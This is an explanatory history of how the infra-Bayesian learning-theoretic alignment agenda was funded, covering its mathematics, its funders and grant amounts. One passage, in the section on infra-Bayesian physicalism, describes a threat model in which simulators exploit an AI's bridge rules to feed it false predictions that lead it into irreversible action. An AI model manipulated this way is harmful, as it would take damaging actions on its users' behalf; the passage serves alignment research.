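# How the infra-Bayesian learning-theoretic alignment agenda was funded

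## The research agenda and the kinds of funder it could turn to

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and former software engineer, first set it out in 2018 and still leads it. She wants a mathematical theory of learning agents that would let someone prove, from stated assumptions, that a given design for a powerful AI will act in its users' interests. The best-known part is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and make decisions when no single probability distribution describes the world well.

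For years the agenda's money came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that paid for much early alignment theory, and from small charitable grants. Its first large funder was a British government agency in 2024, and Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had joined by mid-2026.

### What the agenda aims to prove

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares the result she hopes for to a security proof in cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that reading a message would require solving a problem that everyone believes is hard, though not that nobody will ever read it. People can then argue about whether the problem is hard and whether the software matches the model. Even a secure protocol won't protect a user whose password is easy to guess. A proof of alignment would similarly replace a long chain of plausible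 steps with a list of assumptions that people can check.

She argues against relying on experiments alone because, as she told the interviewer Will Petillo, researchers can measure a trend in today's systems without learning why it holds, and so miss a later change of regime. She is fairly optimistic that the agenda will lead to a solution, but much less sure that the solution will come in time.

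The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, updates on its observations by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy's work aims to fix several defects in AIXI. No computer can run it. It does well on average over a huge collection of hypothetical universes, but may do badly in the one it is actually in. Its reward depends only on its own observations, whereas people also care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. It also has no good way to handle traps, which are mistakes an agent cannot undo.

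Physicalist Superimitation, Kosoy's name for one proposal, is at the applied end of the agenda. Under this proposal, an AI would locate its user as a computation running in the universe and infer the user's values from that computation. Infra-Bayesianism is closer to the foundations, and Kosoy complains that people often mistake it for the whole agenda. It addresses one problem in particular, nonrealizability, which arises when the true environment is not among the hypotheses the agent can consider.

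### When the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior, which gives each one a probability, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. A theorem shows that the learner's predictions about the results of its own actions eventually become accurate if the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero. The theorem does not apply when that probability is zero.

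Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of a learner predicting coin flips. The learner assumes that the flips are independent with a fixed unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. It therefore predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). Now suppose the flips follow a rule: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven flips, five of them heads, the learner puts the chance of another head at 0.67, but the next eight flips are all tails. By flip fifteen its estimate has fallen to 0.35, and the next sixteen flips are all heads. At flip thirty-one it is back at 0.67, and thirty-two tails follow. More data doesn't help, and each stretch of error lasts longer than the one before. A learner whose hypotheses leave out the true rule doesn't always do this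 badly. If heads and tails alternate, the same learner settles on one half, which is a tolerable summary.

The coin example is contrived, but the gap it illustrates is hard to avoid. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that any family of models containing an exact description of physical law would be far too large to work with, since the physical world involves vastly more computation than the agent does. Other agents make the problem worse, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation finishes. A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a rule that it lacks the compute to simulate. The respondent agreed but called such cases rare outside contrived examples.

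### Sets of distributions, and a bet on a coin

In the simplest version of infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, and convex means that it includes every mixture of any two distributions in it. The standard name for such a set is a credal set, a term the philosopher Isaac Levi coined decades ago. Because the hypothesis is a set, it can be true without being complete. For example, it might specify how objects fall but only set limits on what the people in the room will do.

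To decide, the agent looks at each policy (each complete plan for acting), finds the distribution in the set under which that policy does worst, and picks the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in h(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[U]$$

Here $h(\pi)$ is the set of distributions over outcomes that hypothesis $h$ allows if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $U$ is utility.

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads, $p$, lies in [0.4, 0.7]. A bet on either side costs 0.5 and pays 1 if it wins. Betting on heads has an expected value of $p - 0.5$, which is −0.1 at worst. Betting on tails has an expected value of $0.5 - p$, which is −0.2 at worst. Refusing is always worth 0, so the agent, which chooses the option with the best worst case, refuses. A Bayesian has to assign a single probability to heads, and one who chooses the midpoint, 0.55, expects to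 gain 0.05 by betting on heads and takes the bet.

If the range is narrowed to [0.55, 0.7], a bet on heads has an expected value of at least +0.05, so the agent takes it. With the original range, the agent is too cautious to bet, and if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, it gives up 0.1 on average for every bet it declines.

The benefit appears when somebody else chooses the bets. In another of Gelb's examples, a Bayesian called Bob faces two yes-no questions, each with even odds. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and a powerful predictor called Omega picks which question to ask. The bet looks favourable to Bob, but Omega foresees both the answers and his bets, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which happens one time in four, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. If an infra-Bayesian's set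 includes the possibility that the choice of question depends on her mistakes, every bet has a negative worst-case expected value, so she doesn't bet.

Credal sets and worst-case choice both predate the agenda, whose contribution is mostly about learning and updating. In the full theory, each element of the set also has an extra term that records the value at stake in possibilities the evidence has ruled out. This term keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

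Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a clean version of the learning problem. The learner has a class of hypotheses, one of them true, and doesn't know which. Each round it picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and the learner sees an outcome and collects a reward. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

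$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $V^*$ is the most that a player who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee per round. Say the coin's true range is [0.6, 0.8]. Such a player bets heads and guarantees 0.1 a round, or 100 over a thousand rounds, and a learner who made only 70 while working this out has a regret of 30.

A regret bound is a proof that regret cannot grow too fast. If regret grows like the square root of $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Such a bound also limits some of the effect of the pessimism. As Appel and Kosoy note, a real environment may fit several hypotheses at once, and a learner with low regret against all of them must do about as well as the highest payoff that any of them guarantees. For example, such a learner can't keep refusing bets on a steady 60% coin if its class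 contains both "exactly 0.6" and "somewhere in [0.4, 0.7]".

### What it costs and who does it

A funder's money pays for definitions, theorems and bounds of this kind, and each advance matters mainly to specialists. For one standard type of reinforcement learning problem, Appel and Kosoy reduced the growth of regret from $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{1/2}$, with an algorithm too slow to run in practice. Eighteen months later, Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm with the same $T^{1/2}$ growth for a simpler linear problem. They also showed that several small generalisations of that problem are NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for them.

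Experiments have barely begun. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on small problems with a finite number of outcomes, as they report in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). They did this outside Kosoy's group, through a mentoring programme.

The agenda's main expense is employing researchers. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire one more researcher for about a year. She listed salary, employment costs, administrative overhead and conference travel, but no computing costs. Her group, then two people, had spent about $400,000 in the preceding year.

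Kosoy and Alexander (Alex) Appel wrote the original series of posts on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and spent more than fifteen years in software, much of it on computer vision, before alignment became her job. She was a research associate at MIRI when Daniel Filan interviewed her for the podcast AXRP (2021). Gergely Szucs, another collaborator, has used the theory to work out a new interpretation of quantum mechanics, to test whether it can clear up old philosophical puzzles. David Manheim directs the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), the Israeli nonprofit that employs Kosoy, but is not one of the theorists.

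Kosoy also leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a research group separate from ALTER since 2025, and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa. She describes her doctoral research and her work for the two organisations as the same, so funding for this one research programme may appear under several names.

Almost any funder could afford a project this cheap, but judging it is harder. A learning theorist can check whether a proof is correct and whether the bound improves on earlier ones, but may have no view on whether the result brings aligned AI any closer, and a specialist in AI risk who has a view on that may be unable to read the proof.

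Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) gives an idea of the background a reader needs. It ranges from technical papers on regret in reinforcement learning to Yudkowsky and Soares on decision theory. LessWrong, the forum where much of the work first appeared, indexes posts under *Infra-Bayesianism*, and in a fair number of them other people try to explain the theory. One announces a cash prize for restating it in the language of game theory. Kosoy writes that the technical slant of the work leaves people confused about its purpose, and that she has repeatedly had to explain the motivation in private. A funder needs either somebody who can follow the work or a reason to trust somebody who does, and funders differ considerably in how they find that person.

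### How each kind of funder decides

An employer like MIRI had staff who could judge Kosoy's research because they worked on related problems and could understand what she wrote. Kosoy told Petillo that she began by posting ideas on LessWrong and was then invited to workshops. Eventually MIRI said it liked the work and might as well pay for it. But this kind of funding depends on the employer's plans. MIRI later turned to outreach and policy because it believed too little time remained to develop the theory. Kosoy disagreed and continued her research.

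A committee fund collects money from many donors and has a small group of managers decide on applications together. The relevant one here is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes mostly small grants, often to individuals, so a researcher can apply without institutional backing. The managers have to cover everything from policy work to biosecurity, and few of them at any time are likely to know learning theory. Where several managers must agree, an application is in a weak position if one loves it but the rest can't assess it.

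The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, using a method it calls the S-Process. Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes the steps. Each member of a panel of "Recommenders" (six in that round) states how much good another dollar would do at each application, a figure that usually falls as the application receives more money. An algorithm then cycles through the panel, each time assigning a slice of money to whatever that Recommender values most at that point. The panel meets, debates, revises its numbers and runs the simulation again. Meanwhile, the donors set how far to defer to each Recommender, and in that round they could adjust the final amounts.

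Suppose six Recommenders score two projects by the value of the next dollar. One gives some specialised mathematics a 10, and the other five, who can't follow it, give it 0. All six give a well-run training course a 4. If the money is allocated by average score, the course beats the mathematics by 4 to 1.7, and the mathematics gets nothing when money is short. Under the S-Process, the Recommenders take turns allocating slices of the money, so the enthusiast's slices go to the mathematics until its next dollar is worth less to her than the course's.

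SFF says its system is meant to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the panel's average opinion. This suits the LTA about as well as a general-purpose procedure can, because only one Recommender has to be convinced.

It also makes the outcome depend on who is on the panel. One of the three Recommenders who agreed to be named in 2023, Olle Häggström, is a professor of mathematical statistics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names six people, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, none of whom works as a research mathematician. Other Recommenders in both rounds stayed anonymous. An SFF grant is therefore good evidence that at least one Recommender was enthusiastic, but fairly weak evidence that a panel of experts approved. A refusal may mean only that the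 panel that year lacked someone able to appreciate the work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also has a faster route. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 "Speculators", as of February 2025, each with a budget to spend on their own judgement. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* states that individuals choose these grants, not a committee speaking for the fund. The S-Process later assesses what they funded, and SFF raises or cuts their budgets accordingly. According to the funding listing *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, one application covers both routes and applicants can get an answer within a week.

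The two kinds of award overlap, so adding them up can count the same money twice. If the S-Process recommends more than a project's Speculation Grant, SFF deducts the grant from the recommendation; otherwise the project receives only the grant. Lightspeed Grants, a separate round in 2023, borrowed the design. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023) promised decisions in 60 days, with quicker "venture grants" from SFF's Speculators for applicants who couldn't wait.

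SFF's lists also have a column headed "Receiving Charity", which often gives a different name from the project's. In 2023 the Center for Applied Rationality was listed to receive the money for Lightcone Infrastructure, and Players Philanthropy Fund the money for a group named Arkose. In this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity accepts and administers a grant for a project that has no charity of its own. It lets a few researchers accept institutional money without first setting up an institution, but it also means that a search for their names can miss grants that paid for their work. Funders can also pay a researcher directly. Kosoy notes that MIRI and the LTFF paid her rather than CORAL in the year she described.

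Regranting resembles the Speculation Grants but has a different host. On the platform Manifund, individuals called regrantors receive a budget and give it to projects they believe in. Applicants post their plans publicly and answer set questions about their goals, team, likely ways to fail and recent funding. A grant does not need a committee's agreement, but a regrantor who knows the field has to find the proposal while they still have money left.

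A large foundation works through salaried programme staff. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, directed more than $1 billion that year, according to the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026). Staff choose areas, decide what each area needs and look into grants that fit. They can be leading experts in their field. Katharine Collins, a programme officer mentioned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, co-invented a malaria vaccine as a graduate student. A foundation can justify hiring such an expert more easily for malaria, where there is plenty to fund, than for a branch of mathematics with a handful of practitioners. LTA researchers therefore have to persuade a generalist, or an outside adviser whom the generalist trusts.

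In a government research call, the funder makes its main judgement before anyone applies. At Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a programme director with a technical background writes a thesis about what a field is missing, and the agency invites proposals that fit it. Applicants whose work falls outside the thesis have little chance, however good they are. Those whose work fits are spared the hardest part of the argument, which is showing that this kind of mathematics is worth funding, because the funder has already decided that it is.

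## MIRI support and the first Long-Term Future Fund grant, to 2021

### A research associate's pay

MIRI began paying Kosoy in 2015. Its research associates had mostly been unpaid until a summer fundraiser that year brought in a record $632,011. According to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), the institute then made "research associate" a paid position for people at other institutions who spent significant time on MIRI projects. Kosoy was one of seven associates it named. Two others, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, later became full-time MIRI researchers, while Kosoy stayed an associate.

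At the time, she was studying what she called optimal estimators. A computer with limited time can't work out a very distant digit of π, but it can give sensible odds on it. Roughly, an optimal estimator is a fast algorithm whose odds no other fast algorithm can noticeably improve on.

In a forum comment about working conditions at MIRI, Kosoy said that she received funding from the institute but was not an employee and was not privy to its internal operations or secrets. She also criticised its secrecy. She later said that MIRI had granted the money directly to her, not to her research group. MIRI's annual reviews don't state her pay.

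It is harder to date the end of MIRI's support than its beginning. In his second interview with her, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) introduced her as a MIRI research associate who now worked on alignment full-time. In May 2024 her forum profile still listed MIRI and the LTFF as her supporters, and the *Agent Foundations* page of MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, still listed her as a MIRI research associate. By May 2026 her profile listed only CORAL, ALTER and the Technion. If she kept the profile up to date, MIRI supported her for more than eight years.

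MIRI's *Our Team* page still listed her as an associate in December 2024, but it also described her as an algorithm engineer at Epicycle Technologies. She had worked on alignment full-time since at least 2022, so the entry was out of date and is weak evidence that MIRI was still paying her.

Much less is public about Appel. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes Appel as "a MIRI contractor and summer intern" and lists six of Appel's research posts from that year. The summer internship lasted ten weeks. MIRI did not publish the contract's terms, pay or end date. In 2020 it credited Appel as Kosoy's co-author without mentioning a position, and Appel is not on the 2024 team page, so it is unclear whether MIRI paid for Appel's share of the work on infra-Bayesianism.

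### Who paid MIRI

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in August 2016, too late to have funded any of Kosoy's first payments. MIRI raised about $1.58 million in 2015. Its new funders that year included an anonymous donor ($219,000), the Future of Life Institute ($166,943), and Raising for Effective Giving, a charity with roots in professional poker.

Open Philanthropy then made four grants for MIRI's general support, totaling $14.6 million. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki history, gives their dates and the reasons for them.

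| Date | Amount | What settled the amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Strong reservations about MIRI's research kept it small |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | An outside expert had praised one of MIRI's papers, and Open Philanthropy had more grants in the field |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | The combined judgments of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | The combined judgments of the same committee |

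The 2019 grant started at $2,112,500, and Open Philanthropy added the rest that November. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, provided all the money except $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, which came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

MIRI's dependence on Open Philanthropy grew quickly. In 2018 MIRI raised just over $5.1 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $1.4 million, or about 27%, including $150,000 for a separate retraining scheme. When MIRI (2020) announced the last grant, it expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Since all of this general support went into one budget, we can reasonably attribute to Open Philanthropy about 60% of the money MIRI paid Kosoy in 2020.

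In that sense the largest funder in the field was supporting the LTA years before it made a grant for it. But MIRI chose how to spend the money, and Open Philanthropy's decisions were about MIRI as a whole. Two of the four grants came before Kosoy had published the agenda. *Logical Induction*, the paper by Garrabrant and four colleagues that the expert praised in 2017, is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and is not part of the LTA. For the last two grants, Open Philanthropy left the final figure to its "committee for effective altruism support", which in 2020 also set grants for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. A committee funding such different organisations was unlikely to be assessing technical details such as regret bounds.

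Kosoy's work was not MIRI's priority either. From 2017, MIRI put its largest effort into mostly secret projects aimed at new foundations for building AI. Its review of 2018 lists two of her posts under a heading where it scored its progress at 1 ("limited"). MIRI had predicted a 2.

Kosoy's funding also probably didn't depend on Open Philanthropy. MIRI's budget was well under $2 million when it started paying her, and it had other large donors. In 2020 it received $903,000 through SFF, at least $823,000 of it from Jaan Tallinn. In May 2021 it announced two cryptocurrency gifts, $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Together they exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's general support up to then, although the anonymous donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of its gift a year until 2024.

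### The 2018 agenda and a $7,500 prize

Kosoy set out the agenda in an essay she wrote in 2018 for the AI Alignment Prize, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was funding. The essay was an exception for Kosoy, who has said that she rarely publishes posts without substantial new mathematical results, partly because she thinks the field has too much philosophising and too little hard mathematics. She has also said that without the prize she would probably not have written the essay, or would have written it much later.

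It won the first prize of $7,500 among twelve entrants. The judges, Mowshowitz and Slepnev, found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. They particularly liked that she explained her choice of problems concretely enough for others to disagree with her. Zvi Mowshowitz later sat on SFF's 2024 panel.

One problem the agenda studies is traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. For example, an agent might have to choose permanently between two levers, one that pays $1 a day forever and one that pays nothing. If it can't tell them apart, it has an even chance of choosing the wrong one, so its expected regret over $T$ days is $T/2$ whatever algorithm it uses. Most proofs in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or that the learner can start again.

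Kosoy addressed this by letting the agent occasionally hand a decision to an advisor, who might be a person. She assumed that the advisor never falls into a trap and has at least some chance of making the best move. The agent can then learn which actions are safe by watching the advisor, and in the lever example a single delegated pull may be enough. She proved a regret bound for such agents when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite. MIRI (2019) listed the resulting paper, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, among her recent work and noted that she had presented it at a safety workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

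The result depends heavily on the advisor. A person who sometimes walks into traps violates the assumption, and someone who is reliable in familiar situations may not be reliable in new ones.

Demski, a researcher at MIRI, reported that by 2019 he was spending more of his time on learning-theoretic work similar to Kosoy's. He said that around December 2018 he had turned against treating learning and decision-making as separate problems.

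### What the infra-Bayesianism posts added

Kosoy's 2020 sequence with Appel brought sets of probability distributions into the theory of learning agents. An example she discussed with Filan shows why. An agent sees a stream of bits and understands something about the even-numbered ones, but has no idea what governs the odd-numbered ones. Kosoy argued that if the agent is Bayesian, a bad model of the odd bits can also damage what it learns about the even ones.

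Some numbers make this easier to see. Say that the even bits are 1 nine times in ten and the odd bits are always 1. A Bayesian starts with two hypotheses:

- The even bits are 1 with probability 0.9, and the odd bits are fair coin flips.
- The even bits are fair coin flips, and the odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9.

The first hypothesis has the even bits exactly right. But every odd bit multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The even bits lower those odds by less, so each pair of bits multiplies them by about 1.25. After a hundred pairs, the Bayesian will typically favour the second hypothesis by more than three billion to one, and will believe that the even bits are random.

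An infra-Bayesian can use the true hypothesis that each even bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and the odd bits could be anything. An agent that bets $1 at even money on each even bit being 1 will make an average of 80 cents per bet, whatever the odd bits are. Filan asked why the agent couldn't just average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy replied that any average turns the agent back into a Bayesian, with guarantees only for environments that match its prior.

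The posts also dealt with Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave the open one. Because the predictor simulates you, this is another case of nonrealizability. Kosoy said that infra-Bayesian agents behave more or less as functional decision theory recommends, which here means taking only the closed box. MIRI favoured functional decision theory as an account of rational choice, so this result was likely to interest the people paying her.

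Kosoy acknowledged that even the rule for updating on evidence was not entirely new. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule, which she and Appel restated in terms of convex sets and combined with regret bounds.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's work on "Cartesian frames" as its most interesting public research of the year. MIRI liked infra-Bayesianism mainly because it seemed to apply to so many problems, from decision theory to combining probability with logic. This is the clearest published assessment of the work by an organisation that was funding it, but it did not come with any money or new position. In the same post, MIRI's executive director Nate Soares wrote that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and MIRI said it was searching for new plans.

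### The Long-Term Future Fund's $100,000

The first sizeable grant for the LTA by name was $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which dates the payout to 29 November 2020. The fund's *November 2020* (2020) report gives the purpose as creating a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence and its alignment, based on Kosoy's agenda. Ten projects shared about $355,000 in that application round. Kosoy received 28% of it, and the next largest award was at most $55,000. In April 2020, the fund had given $100,000 to MIRI as a whole.

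Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, acknowledged that he did not fully understand the agenda. He relied mainly on references. Researchers at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were strongly positive, as were a few independent researchers. Not all of them thought it was the most promising direction in alignment, but almost all agreed that it was worth pursuing and that Kosoy should be funded to do more of it.

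Habryka also had some evidence of his own. He had benefited from Kosoy's earlier research on quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, and on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. He also admired her published critiques of other researchers' work. These are reasonable grounds for thinking someone a good researcher, but they are weak evidence about whether the LTA will succeed. Habryka did not discuss any particular theorem or mention infra-Bayesianism.

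Even so, this grant excited him more than any other in the round. He had found very few technical alignment researchers he was excited about, and he thought most people struggled to make any headway on the problem. Kosoy's research seemed to him to address the core of the problem and seemed likely to open up further lines of work. The only reservations he published were that his own understanding of the agenda was limited and that the referees were reluctant to rank it first.

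It is unclear how independent the references were. MIRI's researchers were among the few people able to judge the mathematics, but MIRI had been paying Kosoy for five years, which Habryka did not mention. FHI and MIRI also overlapped. Stuart Armstrong, for example, was an FHI researcher and a MIRI research associate. Because Habryka did not name his referees, an outsider can't tell how many separate opinions he had. In the same round, the fund asked Rohin Shah, a well-known AI safety researcher with no connection to the fund, to review its decision on a grant to an anonymous doctoral student, and it named Shah as the reviewer.

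Habryka understandably did not read everything. Filan found that many people were putting off reading the infra-Bayesian posts because they looked mathematical and the benefit was unclear. Kosoy has written that everything of substance she writes is "notoriously difficult for readers to understand" and that few people follow the proofs.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel published *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* in November 2021, a year after the LTFF grant. It concerns how an agent should think about a universe that contains the agent itself. In most models of AI, including AIXI, the agent is outside its environment and its hypotheses must predict what it will observe. The laws of physics alone can't predict this, because they describe particles and fields, not camera pixels. The agent also needs "bridge rules" that translate the physics into observations, and these are extremely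 complicated.

As Kosoy told Filan, this leads to some very odd beliefs. Suppose someone might throw a towel over the AI's camera. The AI could consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, after which a constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this at once, because the laws of physics don't depend on one camera. But "every pixel is black" is a simple event for the AI to describe. If describing it takes 20 extra bits, and each bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight, the absurd theory begins with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Nothing the AI sees before the towel lands can reduce that fraction, because until then the two theories make the same predictions.

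The same flaw might let somebody manipulate the AI. Christiano, who had paid for the 2018 prize, had described a scenario in which intelligent beings in a simpler universe simulate our AI and write its observations somewhere easy to describe in terms of their physics. The bridge rules for the simulation would then be shorter than the true ones. If they are 100 bits shorter, the AI will think the simulation $2^{100}$ times as likely as the real world. The simulators could then feed it a false prediction that leads it to do something irreversible before it discovers the mistake. Kosoy admits this sounds absurd, but finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

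Kosoy's remedy is to have hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, including which computations are running in it. The agent knows its own source code. For each hypothesis, it searches the universe for places where that code is running, and it expects to see the inputs the code receives there if the hypothesis is true. The towel theory now requires specifying one camera in the language of physics, which takes far more than 20 bits. Kosoy also conjectured that agents in the same universe would come to agree, which would block the simulators' attack, but had not proved it.

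The article proved no bounds on how much such an agent might lose, but Kosoy thought its ideas were enough to prove some very simple ones. For example, if the agent can do a free experiment that reveals which universe it is in, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. Her method is to begin with the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something non-trivial to prove, then try to remove them one at a time. Filan asked whether anyone could compute what an infra-Bayesian agent would do. Kosoy said it depends on the agent's prior, as it does for ordinary reinforcement learning. She had some extremely preliminary results suggesting that certain cases were about as hard as their classical versions, but the general question was "very much open".

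## ALTER's founding grants and the FTX bankruptcy, 2021–2023

### A nonprofit in Israel

Until 2021, Kosoy's funding came from MIRI and the LTFF, which paid her directly. That suited one researcher, but a second mathematician would need an employer. In 2021 David Manheim, who worked on biological risk and policy, began setting up ALTER, an organisation that could employ one. Kosoy joined its board.

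ALTER grew out of Effective Altruism Israel, the local branch of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It incorporated as a nonprofit in March 2022, according to a December 2022 eJewishPhilanthropy article, *How FTX's implosion is costing Israel's effective altruism movement*.

A local charity helped Kosoy, who lived in Israel, because it could employ people there, accept money from institutions and pay it out. It also needed no fiscal sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations list ALTER itself, under its Hebrew name, as the charity that received ALTER's first grant. But ALTER had to satisfy Israeli rules before it could operate properly, and in June 2022 it called them a "byzantine mess".

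The LTA was only one of ALTER's interests. ALTER broadly aimed to get academics and policymakers in Israel working on catastrophic risks. In 2022 it ran an AI safety conference at the Technion, with speakers including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Manheim attended the review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. ALTER also wanted Israel to iodise its table salt, because a lack of iodine damages children's brains and the remedy costs about two cents per child per year. It later supported one fellow studying how AI agents cooperate and another working on detecting outbreaks by genetic sequencing. A grant for ALTER's general support could pay for any of this, so not all of ALTER's income should be counted as funding for the LTA.

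### The founding grants

ALTER's first grant was $5,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF that supports the effective altruism movement (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021, *May-August 2021*). The grant covered legal fees, accounting and other set-up costs, while Manheim looked elsewhere for an operating budget. The fund dates the payout to 8 November 2021.

The LTFF then gave Manheim $70,000 in the second half of 2021, which covered six months' salary while he continued his work on biological risk and policy and set up ALTER. According to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, Manheim had planned to work with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, but the institute was unable to pay him, so the LTFF offered to cover his salary at ALTER. Oliver Habryka, who had written up Kosoy's grant a year earlier, also handled this one. He did not investigate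 it in depth because the institute would have been happy to pay for Manheim's time. Habryka does not discuss mathematics or Kosoy in his explanation. The LTFF made the grant to support Manheim, and it incidentally gave the LTA an employer.

The largest founding grant was $400,000 from Jaan Tallinn, which SFF recommended in its first round of 2022 for "general support of ALTER" rather than for the LTA specifically. In June, when the award was still tentative, ALTER planned to spend it on future conferences and keep some in reserve for promising opportunities. It expected the money to last through 2024 or longer, depending on whether it decided to fund more AI safety research, which could have included the LTA.

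The last of ALTER's founding money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022 and hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in the first year. By June the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to a news summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute.

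ALTER received two awards from the Future Fund. One was to cover most of its operations, policy work, conferences and regrants for 18 months. The other was for hiring a researcher to work on Kosoy's agenda, and it came through the fund's regranting program, which gave independent grantmakers budgets to spend at their discretion. Leopold and Beckstead (2022) announced the program in February 2022 in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*. ALTER did not name the person who recommended its regrant.

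This second award complicates the claim that no large funder backed the LTA before 2024, because the Future Fund was large and the regrant named the LTA. But a single outside grantmaker could choose a regrant under this scheme, so the award is weak evidence that the fund's own staff had examined the mathematics and liked it.

The size of the regrant is less certain. The EA Forum's page on ALTER lists a total of $320,000 from the Future Fund without dividing it between the two awards. eJewishPhilanthropy reported about a million shekels, then worth $288,000. Both figures probably refer to the same money, because the shekel fell against the dollar during 2022. The article describes the donation as a grant for iodised salt, but ALTER had described a much broader purpose six months earlier, so the journalist probably picked out one project.

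The $320,000 was probably the operating grant alone, in which case the regrant for the LTA came on top of it. ALTER's updates don't give the regrant's size. The article puts the $320,000 donation at about the size of ALTER's annual budget. At $288,000 a year, 18 months of operations would come to $432,000. The donation would be 74% of that, which fits an award meant to cover "most" of ALTER's operations for 18 months.

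Excluding the regrant, the founding grants total $795,000, of which FTX supplied 40%. The EA Forum page lists over $150,000 for ALTER from EA Funds, which runs both the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund, compared with the $75,000 described here. The difference is probably an earlier grant to Manheim. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $80,000 for him to study the structure of risks from AI, paid that April, about a year before ALTER incorporated.

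### Someone to explain the theory, and someone to extend it

Two advertisements for the LTA appeared within four weeks of each other in March and April 2022. The first was for someone who could explain infra-Bayesianism. In *Job Offering*, Abram Demski wrote that he found the theory very promising. Logical induction, MIRI's earlier theory, can limit an agent's prediction errors, but it is much harder to get from there to a limit on bad decisions, which are what matter for safety. An agent that is wrong about one forecast in a thousand may still do terrible damage if it acts on that forecast. Infra-Bayesianism offered a systematic way to prove limits on decision errors too.

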